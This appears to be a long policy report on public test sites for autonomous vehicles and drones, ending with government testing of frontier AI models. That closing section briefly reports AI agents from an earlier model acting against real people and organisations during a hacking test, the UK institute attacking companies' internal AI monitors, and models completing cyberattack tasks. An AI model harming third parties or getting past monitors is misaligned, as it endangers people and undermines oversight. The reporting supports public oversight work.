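| Work by the Michigan Department of Transportation to turn old roads into a track, through 2018 | $17.6 million | Spent |
| Loan from the Michigan Strategic Fund | $35 million | In forbearance from 2025; the state wants repayments to start |
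| Total | $67.6 million | |

A photographic history of the site, also from Bridge Michigan, puts the state's funding at over $75 million without giving a breakdown, but it also mentions a $67 million investment. The lower figure has better support. At the end of 2016, the center's federal application listed $20 million from the strategic fund and $17.5 million from the transportation department. Gardner Business Media's *Michigan Approves More Funding for Autonomous Vehicle Test Center* reports two further commitments of $15 million each, one from the strategic fund and one from the development corporation, which bring the total to $67.5 million. The higher figure may include later or indirect support.

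Both figures omit some public support. The center operates mostly tax-free until the end of 2031, and it benefited from two federal grants in 2024 totaling $4.8 million. The state and county also contributed 115 acres of disused public road. In its application, the center valued the roads, bridges and other structures there at $88 million. That is a construction value, far more than the state could have sold a closed highway for.

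### Disappointing income and a disputed loan

Companies had contributed $27.1 million by 2022, most of it from five founding sponsors. Gardner Business Media's *Michigan Mobility Proving Grounds Adds Tech Park* lists these as Ford, Toyota, Hyundai, AT&T and the parts supplier Visteon, at $5 million each.

Income from operations never reached the projections, though Bridge Michigan's figures are hard to reconcile. Its 2025 account gives track revenue of $12 million over the first three years and $13.7 million apparently for 2022 to 2024. Its 2026 update reports revenue of more than $6 million in both 2018 and 2022, about $2.2 million in each of 2023 and 2024, and about $2.5 million in 2025. The update's total revenue for 2022 to 2024 is therefore lower than the 2025 account's figure for the track alone. The two accounts probably define revenue differently, but both show that the business failed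 to grow.

Grants were a bigger disappointment. The state had expected them to cover about $60 million of the center's costs initially and then to increase. The center received about $20 million in grants through 2021 and only $3.4 million over the following three years.

The jobs did not arrive either. Subaru was an early customer and planned a research center because of the track, but built it in the next county. When Bridge Michigan published its photographic history, nobody had built on the land set aside for a research park. No count of the jobs created appears to be public. Most of the center's 35,430 square feet of office space has tenants, but at 150 square feet a person, all of it would hold only about 240 people.

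Some self-driving companies closed or cut back, many other tracks were available, and Waymo, the most successful developer, has its own. Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at the research firm Telemetry, also pointed to the growing importance of simulation. He expected some test sites to close because developers eventually have to move from tracks to real roads as their technology matures.

According to an audit completed in March 2025, the center had run operating losses for two years in a row and might have to consider bankruptcy if the state did not forgive the $35 million loan. The center planned to ask for loan forgiveness and ownership of the property.

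The center's finances improved a little in 2025, when it built up a surplus of $1.59 million. Its revenue was about $2.5 million, so some of the surplus probably came from grants or other income. The state then asked for repayments of $1.62 million a year, slightly more than the entire surplus. At that rate, the center would need almost 22 years to repay the loan, without interest.

In spring 2026, while talks about the debt continued, chief executive Reuben Sarkar left to run SAE International. No public evidence suggests that he left because of the debt.

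### The case for forgiving the debt

Paul Krutko, a founder of the center and its treasurer, says it was never supposed to make money and was always meant to be an open facility for the industry. Governments do build many useful things that never pay for themselves, so his argument could justify changing the center's deal with Michigan, but it doesn't describe the existing deal well. Michigan lent this money, and the strategic fund's loan was meant to get the center to a point where it could repay the state and take over the property. The contract for the smaller loan allowed forgiveness, but Danielle Emerson, the development corporation's spokesperson, says the contract for the larger one clearly requires repayment.

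Krutko also says that the center is now the only one of the ten designated sites to offer a full range of testing. Some of the others may indeed not offer one, but Florida has been expanding SunTrax.

John Rakolta, a developer who took part in early discussions about the site, argues that if the state pushes so hard that the center closes, it will have spent $67 million for nothing. Michigan can't get that money back either way, so it has to compare the benefits of keeping the track open with those of other uses of the land. Those uses are limited because environmental rules require the old factory's concrete to stay in place over the pollution. The University of Michigan has considered the campus for a data and research center it is planning with Los Alamos National Laboratory, and that might be one of the few uses worth more than a track.

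The track could not have repaid its full cost in any case. Spread over 20 years without interest, $67.6 million comes to about $3.4 million a year, which is more than the center's total revenue in 2025. Supporters initially said the plan carried little risk because federal grants seemed assured and companies had promised support, but the state went ahead without a binding commitment from the federal government.

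### The center's customers

About 50 companies used the center in its first two years or so. Three to five were there on a typical day, which its managers estimated was 30% of capacity. In 2025 customers booked the track on 229 days, close to nine in ten weekdays. The capacity estimate and the booking count don't show whether the site got busier, because a day may count as booked whether a customer reserves one intersection or the whole site.

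Ford was a heavy user despite having its own tracks. A Ford analyst said the center allowed highly customised, repeatable tests and made it easier to work with suppliers. The US Department of Energy used the highway loop to test platooning, in which trucks follow one another closely under automatic control, at higher speeds and with smaller gaps than public roads would allow. More recently, Visteon completed what it called the first highway-autopilot drive on the loop, according to Hoodline's *Willow Run Shakeup* (2026), which summarises a report in Crain's Detroit Business. The center has also expanded into hydrogen, vehicle charging, underwater drones and automated snow clearing.

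Very little of what came out of this work is public. Visteon's announcement is publicity and seems to have included no test data. The clearest public results are the general findings from the Detroit shuttle project, whose federal grant required the partners to share data. No similar rule covered Ford or Visteon, and it is unclear whether any customer ever gave its Willow Run results to a safety regulator.

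### Mcity's members and remote users

Mcity is a much smaller site, and the University of Michigan runs it mainly for research. According to Mcity, the state transportation department helped design it and pay for its construction. When the track opened in 2015, leading member companies pledged $1 million each over three years and affiliates $150,000. By the end of 2016 the university's wider mobility programme, which managed Mcity, had more than 70 member companies. The top tier has included a law firm, Covington & Burling, which wrote papers for Mcity on access to transport data.

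Mcity's members pay for research as well as access. According to its *2021-2022 Progress Report*, Mcity had spent $3.5 million since 2020 on 17 projects, with subjects ranging from cybersecurity to motion sickness. It had funded nearly 90 research projects under its previous director, Huei Peng. The membership period then in force ended in June 2024. It is unclear what companies pay now, or how many days they use the track.

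Federal agencies have mostly paid for specific projects. The Department of Energy gave Mcity researchers $2.7 million in 2015 to study how much energy connected and automated vehicles might save. In 2022 the National Science Foundation provided $5.1 million to open Mcity's track to researchers elsewhere, many of whom have neither a track nor a test car. These researchers design and adjust a scenario in Mcity's simulation. Staff then run it with a real car that reacts to virtual vehicles, and the researchers take part over the internet.

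This is probably the best example of public money giving track access to people who otherwise could not have had it. A graduate student in another state can learn something from an afternoon at Mcity, while Ford could have tested elsewhere. Mcity does not seem to have published the number of outside teams that have used the system, which would show how well it works.

Mcity also has the best publication record. It published full scores for Autoware from its safety assessment, with enough detail for other researchers to criticise the method. A university would be expected to publish, because publication helps researchers win grants and advance their careers. The results for commercial cars are still private.

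The National Transportation Safety Board also visited Mcity, in October 2022, to discuss connected vehicles, which exchange data by radio, and watched demonstrations on the track. Earlier that year, the agency that buys the federal government's cars held a meeting there about electric vehicles. No regulator examined a self-driving car during either visit.

### GoMentum and SunTrax

The Contra Costa Transportation Authority (CCTA), a public agency in California that manages a county sales tax for transport, founded GoMentum Station. In September 2022 the local AAA motoring club was managing it (CCTA, 2022). By June 2026 the authority's director described the site as "owned and operated by CCTA" in a set of slides, *Advancing Accessible Autonomous Mobility* (Haile, 2026). "Owned" presumably refers to the testing business, because the Navy had not yet handed over all the land.

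GoMentum's partners have included carmakers and suppliers. The Contra Costa Transportation Authority announced partnerships with the parts supplier Sumitomo Electric in 2017 and the Toyota Research Institute in 2018. Shuttle projects have been a steadier use of the site. The bus operator First Transit signed on as its exclusive transit partner and planned a pilot project with a shuttle from the French company EasyMile, which had recently started a second phase of testing at an office park in San Ramon. The authority has since used the site for tests and public demonstrations with two more shuttle companies, Beep and May Mobility, according to its *International Transportation Leaders Converge in Contra Costa*.

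The site was still in use in 2026. Haile's slides describe closed-course training there for May Mobility's vehicle operators, followed by approval from the California Department of Motor Vehicles. This is one of the few cases where work at a public track led directly to a regulator's decision, although the decision concerned the operators rather than the software.

GoMentum's future depends on housing. Concord marked the old weapons station for redevelopment in 2006 (McMenamin, 2026, *Concord weighs $1M to guard former naval weapons station ahead of redevelopment*). Car testing began there years later, so the authority has only ever had temporary use of the land. This kept the cost down and makes closure less of a loss than it would be in Michigan. Public records don't make clear how much the site has earned or how many days customers have used it.

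SunTrax has cost far more than GoMentum appears to have cost, and its use is even harder to trace. Florida does not seem to publish a customer list, the number of days booked or the track's income from testing. The site has an obvious public use in testing toll equipment, but outsiders cannot judge whether self-driving companies have used it enough to justify the rest of its cost.

### Confidential customers

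The table groups the known users of these sites by type. It also includes the Army's own site, one of the ten designated in 2017. Companies announce partnerships more often than tests, so the table probably omits some customers and overstates how active others were.

| Users | Known examples | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Carmakers | Ford, Toyota and Hyundai at the American Center for Mobility; Toyota Research Institute at GoMentum | No test results |
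| Suppliers | Visteon at the American Center for Mobility; Sumitomo Electric at GoMentum | One announced highway drive, without data |
| Start-ups and shuttle companies | May Mobility at Mcity, the American Center for Mobility and GoMentum; EasyMile and Beep at GoMentum | General findings and some data from federally funded projects |
| Universities | University of Michigan researchers and remote users at Mcity | Research papers, including full scores for Autoware |
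| Military | The Army at its Aberdeen Test Center | Unclear; there is little sign of military customers at the other sites |
| Civilian agencies | Department of Energy truck tests at the American Center for Mobility | Unclear for the truck tests |
| Safety regulators | Visits to Mcity and GoMentum | No published test of a self-driving car |

The federal regulator does its track tests in Ohio, which partly explains the absence of regulators among the users of these sites. States paid for several of the sites but do not appear to have used them to check the autonomous cars on their own streets. Detroit did ask for tests, as the customer for a shuttle service.

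Confidentiality is part of what a public track sells. A carmaker with its own course is unlikely to rent another where rivals might watch a prototype fail. The American Center for Mobility let customers reserve the whole site for sensitive work, and it would probably have lost business it needed if it had required them to publish their results. Private tests can also make the public safer when engineers fix the problems they find, though nobody outside the companies can say how often that happened.

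Secrecy about basic facts is harder to defend, because a site could publish the days booked by each type of customer, and the income from each, without revealing anything about a prototype. TRC Inc. in Ohio already discloses how much of its income comes from its largest customers, and it still has large customers. Such figures would at least show taxpayers whether they were subsidising start-ups and researchers or some of the world's largest carmakers.

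Governments could get more than that in return for new money. The American Center for Mobility promised in 2016 that when it tested for a public agency, it would release whatever data the agency required. If Michigan forgives or postpones the $35 million loan, it could ask for track time in exchange and have an outside examiner publish the results. The center's 2025 revenue averaged about $11,000 per booked day. At that rate, the $1.62 million a year Michigan is asking for would pay for nearly 150 days of testing a year.

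## Drone test sites and government tracks abroad

American carmakers could do without the public tracks because many had their own and could also test on ordinary roads. Drone companies had less choice because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which controls American airspace, still approved commercial drone flights case by case when Congress ordered the first drone test sites in 2012. A test site could therefore offer a company both permission to fly and a place to do it. Some governments abroad require a track test before autonomous vehicles can drive on public roads.

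### Nine drone test sites

The 2012 law called for six sites. The FAA received proposals from 25 applicants in 24 states and announced its choices in December 2013, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's audit *FAA Faces Significant Barriers to Safely Integrate Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2014). The first site opened in April 2014, 14 months late. Congress had the FAA add a seventh in 2016. The FAA announced two more in January 2026, with the Choctaw Nation of Oklahoma and the Indiana Economic Development Corporation (FAA, 2026).

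Public bodies run the sites. The first seven operators were four public universities, two state governments and an airport in New York. A site can cover more than one location, and the Alaska one also had permission to fly at ranges in Hawaii, Oregon and Tennessee. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office, explains that a customer could lease its drone to a site, whose staff then flew it under an authorisation the site already held. This could be much quicker than applying to the FAA directly.

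The sites logged 14,917 test flights between April 2015 and the end of 2018.

| Site | Flights in 2016 | Flights in 2018 | Total, April 2015 to 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 1,176 | 760 | 4,379 |
| Texas | 1,432 | 364 | 3,078 |
| North Dakota | 1,595 | 199 | 2,410 |
| New York | 688 | 777 | 2,168 |
| Nevada | 805 | 90 | 1,456 |
| Alaska | 309 | 410 | 1,159 |
| New Mexico | 3 | 188 | 267 |
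| All sites | 6,008 | 2,788 | 14,917 |

The number of flights logged at the test sites fell by more than half from 2016 to 2018. In August 2016 a new rule let certified pilots fly small drones by day, at low altitude and within sight, without asking the FAA each time, so companies no longer needed a test site for simple flights. The fall overstates the loss of business, because the sites didn't have to log flights made under the new rule, and some sites said their remaining work had become more complex. Still, much of the demand for the sites had evidently come from the earlier restriction on drone flights.

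More than 440 public and private users had worked with the sites by the time of the audit. One of them, an insurance company, spent over a year at the Virginia site building a safety case for inspecting damaged houses by drone. The work included dozens of experiments, some on what happens if a drone loses power above a person. In November 2018 the FAA allowed the company to fly over people and beyond the operator's sight in sparsely populated areas across the country. None of the American car tracks has a comparable public example of closed testing that led a regulator to approve a vehicle's operation.

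The FAA did not pay for the sites' general operations. They relied on customers' fees, state money and research contracts, and NASA was the largest source for some. Like the American Center for Mobility, they had trouble covering their costs. The National Academy of Public Administration's *FAA UAS and AAM Integration* (2025) found that they still had spare capacity and were reluctant to hire staff or buy equipment without a steady income. They competed with one another, with military and NASA ranges, and with sites abroad. The academy also says customers had to get their own FAA authorisation, which took 30 to 90 days and might not be granted. If so, the sites had lost some of the advantage that GAO described.

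### What the FAA did with the results

The FAA opened the drone test sites without deciding what it wanted to learn from them. It told the DOT Office of Inspector General (OIG) that it could not direct the sites' research because it was not funding it. The OIG recommended that the FAA identify the data it needed from each site. The FAA replied that it would review the sites' research plans, ask for any relevant results, and produce some output by the end of 2017. The OIG objected that this did not meet the intent of its recommendation, which was for the FAA to identify its needs early enough to influence the testing.

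Five years later, the FAA had a database of flights, with their durations, accidents and lost radio links, but no plan for analysing it. GAO found that the FAA had used test-site data directly "in a few cases". One was a noise standard, for which the data came from a separate research programme that had used a site. FAA officials also watched test-site drones fly safely under broad permissions, and then felt able to give other operators more freedom. This was a real regulatory benefit, but a rather small one for a programme whose stated purpose included supplying evidence for national rules.

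The FAA wrote a data analysis plan in September 2020 and published more about the programme on its website, and GAO closed both of its recommendations. The closures confirmed that the plan existed, but did not establish that anyone had since changed a rule because of the data.

Data ownership was harder to resolve. The paying customer owns most of what a test produces, often under a nondisclosure agreement, while the FAA gets basic flight data. Results were easier to obtain when the FAA shared the cost. From 2019 it matched companies' spending on selected projects at the sites, awarding 35 contracts to 27 companies over five rounds. The National Academy of Public Administration counted public reports from only 3 of the 12 projects in the first two rounds but from all 17 in the next two, although publication was still not compulsory. A 2024 law has since required the FAA to set data-sharing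 requirements for the sites. The academy also recommended that the agency ask Congress for money to support the sites' basic operations.

A June 2025 audit of BEYOND, a related programme, found some of the same weaknesses. In BEYOND, state, local and tribal bodies work with companies on flights beyond the operator's sight. Three of its eight lead participants now also run test sites. McNabb's (2025) *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain* reports that FAA approvals for such flights rose from 1,229 in 2020 to 26,870 in 2023. But the auditors found that the FAA was not using comprehensive data from its partnerships to inform its rules, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*. Some of the data were also wrong. One operator said it had flown without a visual observer, a person on the ground who watches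 for other aircraft, but the FAA's records showed that it had used one. Flying without observers was a main goal of BEYOND, yet fewer than 763 of its more than 40,000 long-distance flights were made without them.

This evidence was meant to support a rule allowing routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. The FAA proposed the rule in August 2025 and must by law finish it by 7 December 2026. According to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, the White House's regulatory reviewers still had the final text on 3 December. It is unclear how much flights at the test sites shaped the rule. GAO's separate recommendation that the FAA write a complete strategy for integrating drones was still open in March.

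A 2025 executive order told the FAA to make more use of the drone test sites. *FAA Awards $12 Million for BVLOS Drone Research* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency awarded $12 million to 19 research projects through the same funding programme. Several concern equipment that helps drones avoid other aircraft. But if the final rule makes long flights routine, the sites may lose their simpler work again, as they did after 2016.

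### Singapore's staged test

Singapore's Land Transport Authority requires a safety assessment and its own authorisation before a developer can try an automated vehicle on public roads. Since November 2017, much of the physical testing has taken place at CETRAN, a test centre in the west of the island. Nanyang Technological University, which is publicly funded, runs the centre on land from JTC, the government agency for industrial land. The circuit has junctions, crossings, bus stops, a rain machine and a section that staff can flood.

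The authority's scheme has stages called milestones. Broadly, a developer first describes its vehicle, the planned route and the risks. The vehicle then takes the Milestone 1 assessment, which covers basic control, responses to simple hazards and the safety operator's ability to take over. If it passes, the developer can begin trials in an approved area with an operator on board. The developer must also carry insurance or leave a deposit, and fit a data recorder. Later stages cover harder conditions and, eventually, driving without the operator. The Chinese developer WeRide announced in late 2023 that its driverless bus had passed Milestone 1.

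This is close to the driving test that Henry Liu wants for the United States. The centre runs the test, a government authority decides, and the result determines whether the vehicle can go on the road. But Singapore does not appear to publish how many vehicles have passed or failed. Data on first-attempt failures would be especially useful. If nearly every vehicle passes first time, outsiders can't tell whether the test is too easy or developers are waiting until they are ready.

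The circuit is also very small, at about two hectares (five acres), the area of a square about 140 metres on each side. A car accelerating gently to 40 mph needs about 80 metres, and then 32 more to stop for the pedestrian in the dark coat. That test just fits, but a motorway test would have to happen elsewhere.

The university also has some stake in the results, because it developed a driverless bus with Volvo and put it through early tests at CETRAN before announcing it in 2019. The transport authority makes the final decision, which limits the conflict of interest, but an independent examiner would be better placed to assess the university's own vehicle.

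Singapore has moved autonomous vehicles onto public roads gradually. In 2025 the authority chose Grab, working with WeRide, and ComfortDelGro, working with Pony.ai, to run autonomous shuttles in the Punggol district. The vehicles were to learn the routes without passengers, then carry the public with safety operators on board. Passing the track test therefore gives a vehicle access to supervised road driving, where the authority can look for problems that would not appear on a five-acre circuit.

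### Beijing's permits

Beijing also required testing on closed sites before public roads when it issued its first road-test permits in March 2018. A developer had to drive its car for 5,000 kilometres on designated closed sites and pass an assessment there before it could apply. The city graded permits from T1 to T5, with higher levels requiring the car to handle more complicated traffic. The internet company Baidu received the first permits, at level T3, and reached T4 in 2019. The city initially opened 105 kilometres of road for the trials, all outside the Fifth Ring Road.

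The distance requirement is less demanding than it sounds. By the 3/n rule, 5,000 kilometres (about 3,100 miles) without a crash would rule out only a crash rate above roughly one per 1,000 miles, more than 300 times the human rate in the Michigan records. Driving that far can reveal crude faults and persuade officials that a company is serious, but assessing particular manoeuvres probably improves safety more.

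Beijing published figures showing that, by the end of 2018, it had issued permits for 56 cars from eight companies, which had driven about 154,000 kilometres on public roads. Baidu accounted for roughly nine-tenths of the distance. The figures do not include companies that tried to get permits and failed.

National rules followed in April 2018. They required an approved third-party laboratory to carry out 14 kinds of closed-site test, including responses to traffic lights, pedestrians and roundabouts, and cities could add their own requirements. Companies that wanted to operate in several cities complained of repeating much the same tests, and revised rules in 2021 encouraged cities to accept one another's results. A company whose car has passed a test of stopping for a dummy in Beijing shouldn't have to repeat it in Shanghai, although it might well need to show that the car can handle Shanghai's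 roads.

### K-City and ZalaZONE

South Korea's government completed the first phase of K-City in December 2018 for about 12.5 billion won, or $11 million. The Korea Transportation Safety Authority, a public body, runs it beside its existing vehicle test centre in Hwaseong. The government wanted Korean companies to catch up in automated driving, and K-City gives them a mock city and motorway with fast 5G connections. SK Telecom used it in early 2018 to demonstrate two automated cars exchanging data. The government has offered free track time to universities and small firms. K-City thus has a clearer public purpose than a site that mainly rents to large carmakers, but consistent figures for who uses it and how often are hard to find.

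Korea issued its first permit for an automated test car to Hyundai in 2016, before K-City opened, so testing there cannot have been a condition of road access from the beginning. Use of the track is still best described as voluntary. However, the transport authority's engineers check test vehicles before the ministry grants a permit, so some government testing does inform the permit decision. Korea, like the United States, relies on self-certification for ordinary cars, and its permit checks show that a country can keep self-certification for cars on sale while having officials examine experimental vehicles.

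The Hungarian state built ZalaZONE on about 265 hectares (650 acres) outside Zalaegerszeg. Its planned cost was 45 billion forints, roughly €140 million at the time and more than twice what Michigan put into the American Center for Mobility. The first parts opened in 2019 under a state-owned company. ZalaZONE has braking surfaces and handling courses for ordinary cars as well as a mock city, so it does not depend entirely on self-driving companies for business.

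ZalaZONE was meant to persuade foreign carmakers and suppliers that already had factories in Hungary to do more of their engineering there. The best-known company to arrive nearby is the German arms maker Rheinmetall, which opened an armoured-vehicle factory in Zalaegerszeg in 2023. The track may have helped attract it, but the Hungarian army was buying the vehicles and the state was a partner in the business, so the factory is weak evidence that a track alone can draw companies. ZalaZONE does not seem to publish how many days are booked or how much of its income comes from each customer. Developers don't have to use it before testing on Hungarian roads, and a carmaker seeking European type approval can do its tests elsewhere.

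### Compulsory and voluntary use

| Case | Did developers have to use it? | Did results feed an official decision? |
|---|---|---|
| American public car tracks | No | Rarely, as far as outsiders can tell |
| FAA drone test sites | No, though they could offer quicker permission | Sometimes for one operator; seldom for general rules before 2020 |
| CETRAN, Singapore | A safety assessment is compulsory, and CETRAN is the main place for track tests | Yes, on road trials |
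| Designated sites, Beijing | Yes, under the 2018 permit system | Yes, on road-test permits |
| K-City, South Korea | No | Partly, through the authority's permit checks |
| ZalaZONE, Hungary | No | No clear public example |

The American car tracks are fairly typical of sites that developers may use or ignore. Test results affected official decisions most reliably when an official needed them to decide on an application, as in Singapore and Beijing. The Virginia insurer's case was similar, although nobody compelled the company to take part, because it needed evidence for a permission it wanted. The FAA's wider programme had public operators and provided regular reports to a regulator that said it wanted data, but nobody had specified which decision most of the flights were meant to inform.

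It is much harder to say whether compulsory track tests made the roads safer. No common set of crash rates covers these places, and Singapore's early fleets were tiny. The prospect of an enormous market also gave China's developers a reason to accept tests that might have driven them away from a smaller country. Singapore is a single city with one transport authority, while the United States splits responsibility between federal and state governments. Any of these factors, or the cars themselves, could explain a difference in results between these places.

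The legal step from voluntary to compulsory testing can be small, as it is in California. The state already requires companies to certify that they have tested their vehicles under controlled conditions before they apply for a road-test permit, but each company chooses its own tests and judges the results. California could require a third-party test at the same point, on any suitable track, unless a future federal standard prevented it.

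## Public testing of AI models and who it serves

In the United States, a company can release a general-purpose AI model without the kind of permit that California requires for testing a self-driving car. These models, which include the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, write software, answer medical questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own as agents. Britain and the United States have each set up a team of government specialists to test the most capable ones, often called frontier models. The European Union has also paid for sites where companies can test AI for farms, hospitals, factories and cities. The British and American teams need servers rather than land, but they usually need the developer's permission to test a model before its release.

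### Budgets, staff and users

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, reports having more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year, which is more than Michigan's total contribution to the American Center for Mobility. The institute began testing in November 2023 and had tested more than 30 frontier models by December 2025, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). Some of its leaders used to work for companies whose models it tests. Its chief technology officer, for example, led OpenAI's governance team. People with that background know where to look for faults, but they may be slow to think badly of former colleagues.

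The American team belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The team began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CAISI is much smaller than its British counterpart. Gold's *‘It feels like early COVID’* put its staff at roughly 30 in August 2026.

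Published figures for CAISI's budget differ. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives about $15 million for 2026, because it includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Even the higher figure is small for an agency meant to keep up with some of the richest companies. Representative Jay Obernolte, who wants to establish CAISI in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

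The EU's Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs) serve a different kind of customer. The four facilities cover farming, health, manufacturing and cities, and have locations in 16 member states. Each has a budget of €40 million to €60 million, according to the European Commission's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs)*. Half comes from the EU's Digital Europe Programme, and the rest from other public funds or the partners' own resources. Each facility is a network of partners rather than a single site. One partner in the health network is RISE, the Swedish state institute that also owns the AstaZero test track.

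The facilities are for companies with a product close to market, especially small ones. *TEF* (Barbieri, 2025) advertises free testing for start-ups and small firms through the manufacturing network, on real production lines or in similar conditions. The health network, TEF-Health, offers discounts and scores applicants. In one call, it gave 15 of the 100 points for a realistic budget and a solid financial record, which may have counted against the youngest firms. LNE, the French national testing laboratory, says the tests can help firms comply with the EU's AI Act. The total number of firms served is hard to find, so outsiders cannot easily judge what the combined budget of €160 million to €240 million has bought.

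| Body | Who owns it? | Who pays? | Who designs the test? | Who sees the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, UK | The government | Taxpayers | The institute | The government and the developer; the public sees some results |
| CAISI, US | The government | Taxpayers | CAISI, sometimes with the British institute | The government; since 2025 the public has mainly seen assessments of Chinese models |
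| TEFs, EU | Networks of research bodies, laboratories and other partners | The EU, other public funds, the partners and some customers | The facility, to suit the customer's product | Mainly the customer, as far as outsiders can tell |

### Access before release

OpenAI and Anthropic first made agreements with the American team in 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had updated their agreements by then. All the agreements are voluntary. *US to evaluate upcoming models* notes that the administration did not disclose their terms, and Gold reports that the White House had CAISI delete the announcement a few days later. Much of what outsiders know about the access therefore comes from the published tests.

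CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how the center tests American models for comparison. It sends them tasks through an API, the online connection that business customers use, so the models stay on servers outside CAISI's control. When it measures a model's capabilities, CAISI uses a version without system-level safeguards, such as separate filters that block dangerous requests. This version keeps the refusals that the developer trained into the model. CAISI therefore has more access than an ordinary customer, but it still tests the model from the outside, much as Mcity tests a car.

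The British institute sometimes examines more than the finished model. It says companies give it privileged access to how they develop their models, and in July 2026 it described attacking the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their own systems. A test of the model alone would leave out these monitors, just as a track test of a robotaxi usually leaves out the remote staff.

A June 2026 executive order is the best public guide to the time allowed for testing. It calls for a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access 30 days before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*. Lawfare reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models the arrangement covers, based on classified tests of their hacking ability. The White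 House finished the detailed framework in August but had not released it by mid-October, when Conner (2026) still asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered.

The government also decides what gets published. In June, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. NIST lists assessments of Chinese models from July, a later entry on another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, and new guidance on testing, so ABC News goes too far in saying that the center has stopped publishing its research. But the center no longer publishes the kind of report that the American and British teams released together in late 2024 on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Those reports came out after the models did, so even then the public could not use them to decide whether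 a release was wise.

Developers can also refuse testing, as Anthropic did in September 2026 when it withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British institute before release. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Only days earlier, the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

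An accident may explain the refusal. During a routine test of hacking ability at the institute, agents running the earlier Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations, so the institute had in effect tested the model among people who never agreed to take part. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that a human rejected the agents' code and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic then paused some external hacking tests. The American framework could be another reason, since Conner could not tell whether it lets companies share unreleased models with foreign governments.

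### A joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, offered its Kimi K3 model as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, by 27 July. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model privately and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The weight release therefore mattered more for safety than the online launch, and the British and American teams published a joint assessment four days before it was due.

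*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking ability. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests UK AISI and CAISI could run. They began with 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, and asked the model to turn each into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest earlier open-weight model. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

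The teams then had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. At that rate, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. However, the network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders had deliberately left a way through.

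Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The assessment gave companies with weak defences a useful warning early enough for them to act, but the two teams could not make Moonshot delay releasing the weights or improve the safeguards. A week was only enough time for a narrow test. The teams called the results preliminary and updated the page in August.

### GLM-5.2 without the developer's help

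CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 shows that an examiner can test a model without the developer's help once the weights are public. Z.ai, another Chinese company, released the model on 16 June 2026. CAISI downloaded it from a public website and ran it on its own cloud servers, without using Z.ai's service. The report is dated 8 July but quotes a company valuation from 17 July, so the work evidently took between three and five weeks. The executive order's 30 days would barely be enough for a test like this.

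An examiner working alone can make a model look worse than it is by setting it up badly. To guard against this, CAISI used Z.ai's recommended settings and first reproduced two of the company's published scores. It also used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, because scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. A car examiner could similarly repeat a manufacturer's braking test before running new ones.

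Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of two American models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but an independent test found it further behind Opus 4.8 than a public test had. On the public test, a well-known one that involves fixing software, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.8 scored 87%. On CAISI's private test, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another language, they scored 42% and 61%. The gap may be wider partly because the task is different, but Z.ai could not have practised for a test it had never seen. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but helped with all ten of the longer attack-building tasks.

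This method works only for open-weight models, and only after release. If Anthropic or OpenAI keeps a model on its own servers and refuses access, a government without the legal power to compel access cannot download the model for testing.

### Legal powers in December 2026

Since 2 August, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For an evaluation, the Commission can demand access through an API or to the source code, and can appoint independent experts. A developer that refuses risks a fine, so the Commission no longer depends on voluntary cooperation. No completed evaluation appears to be public yet.

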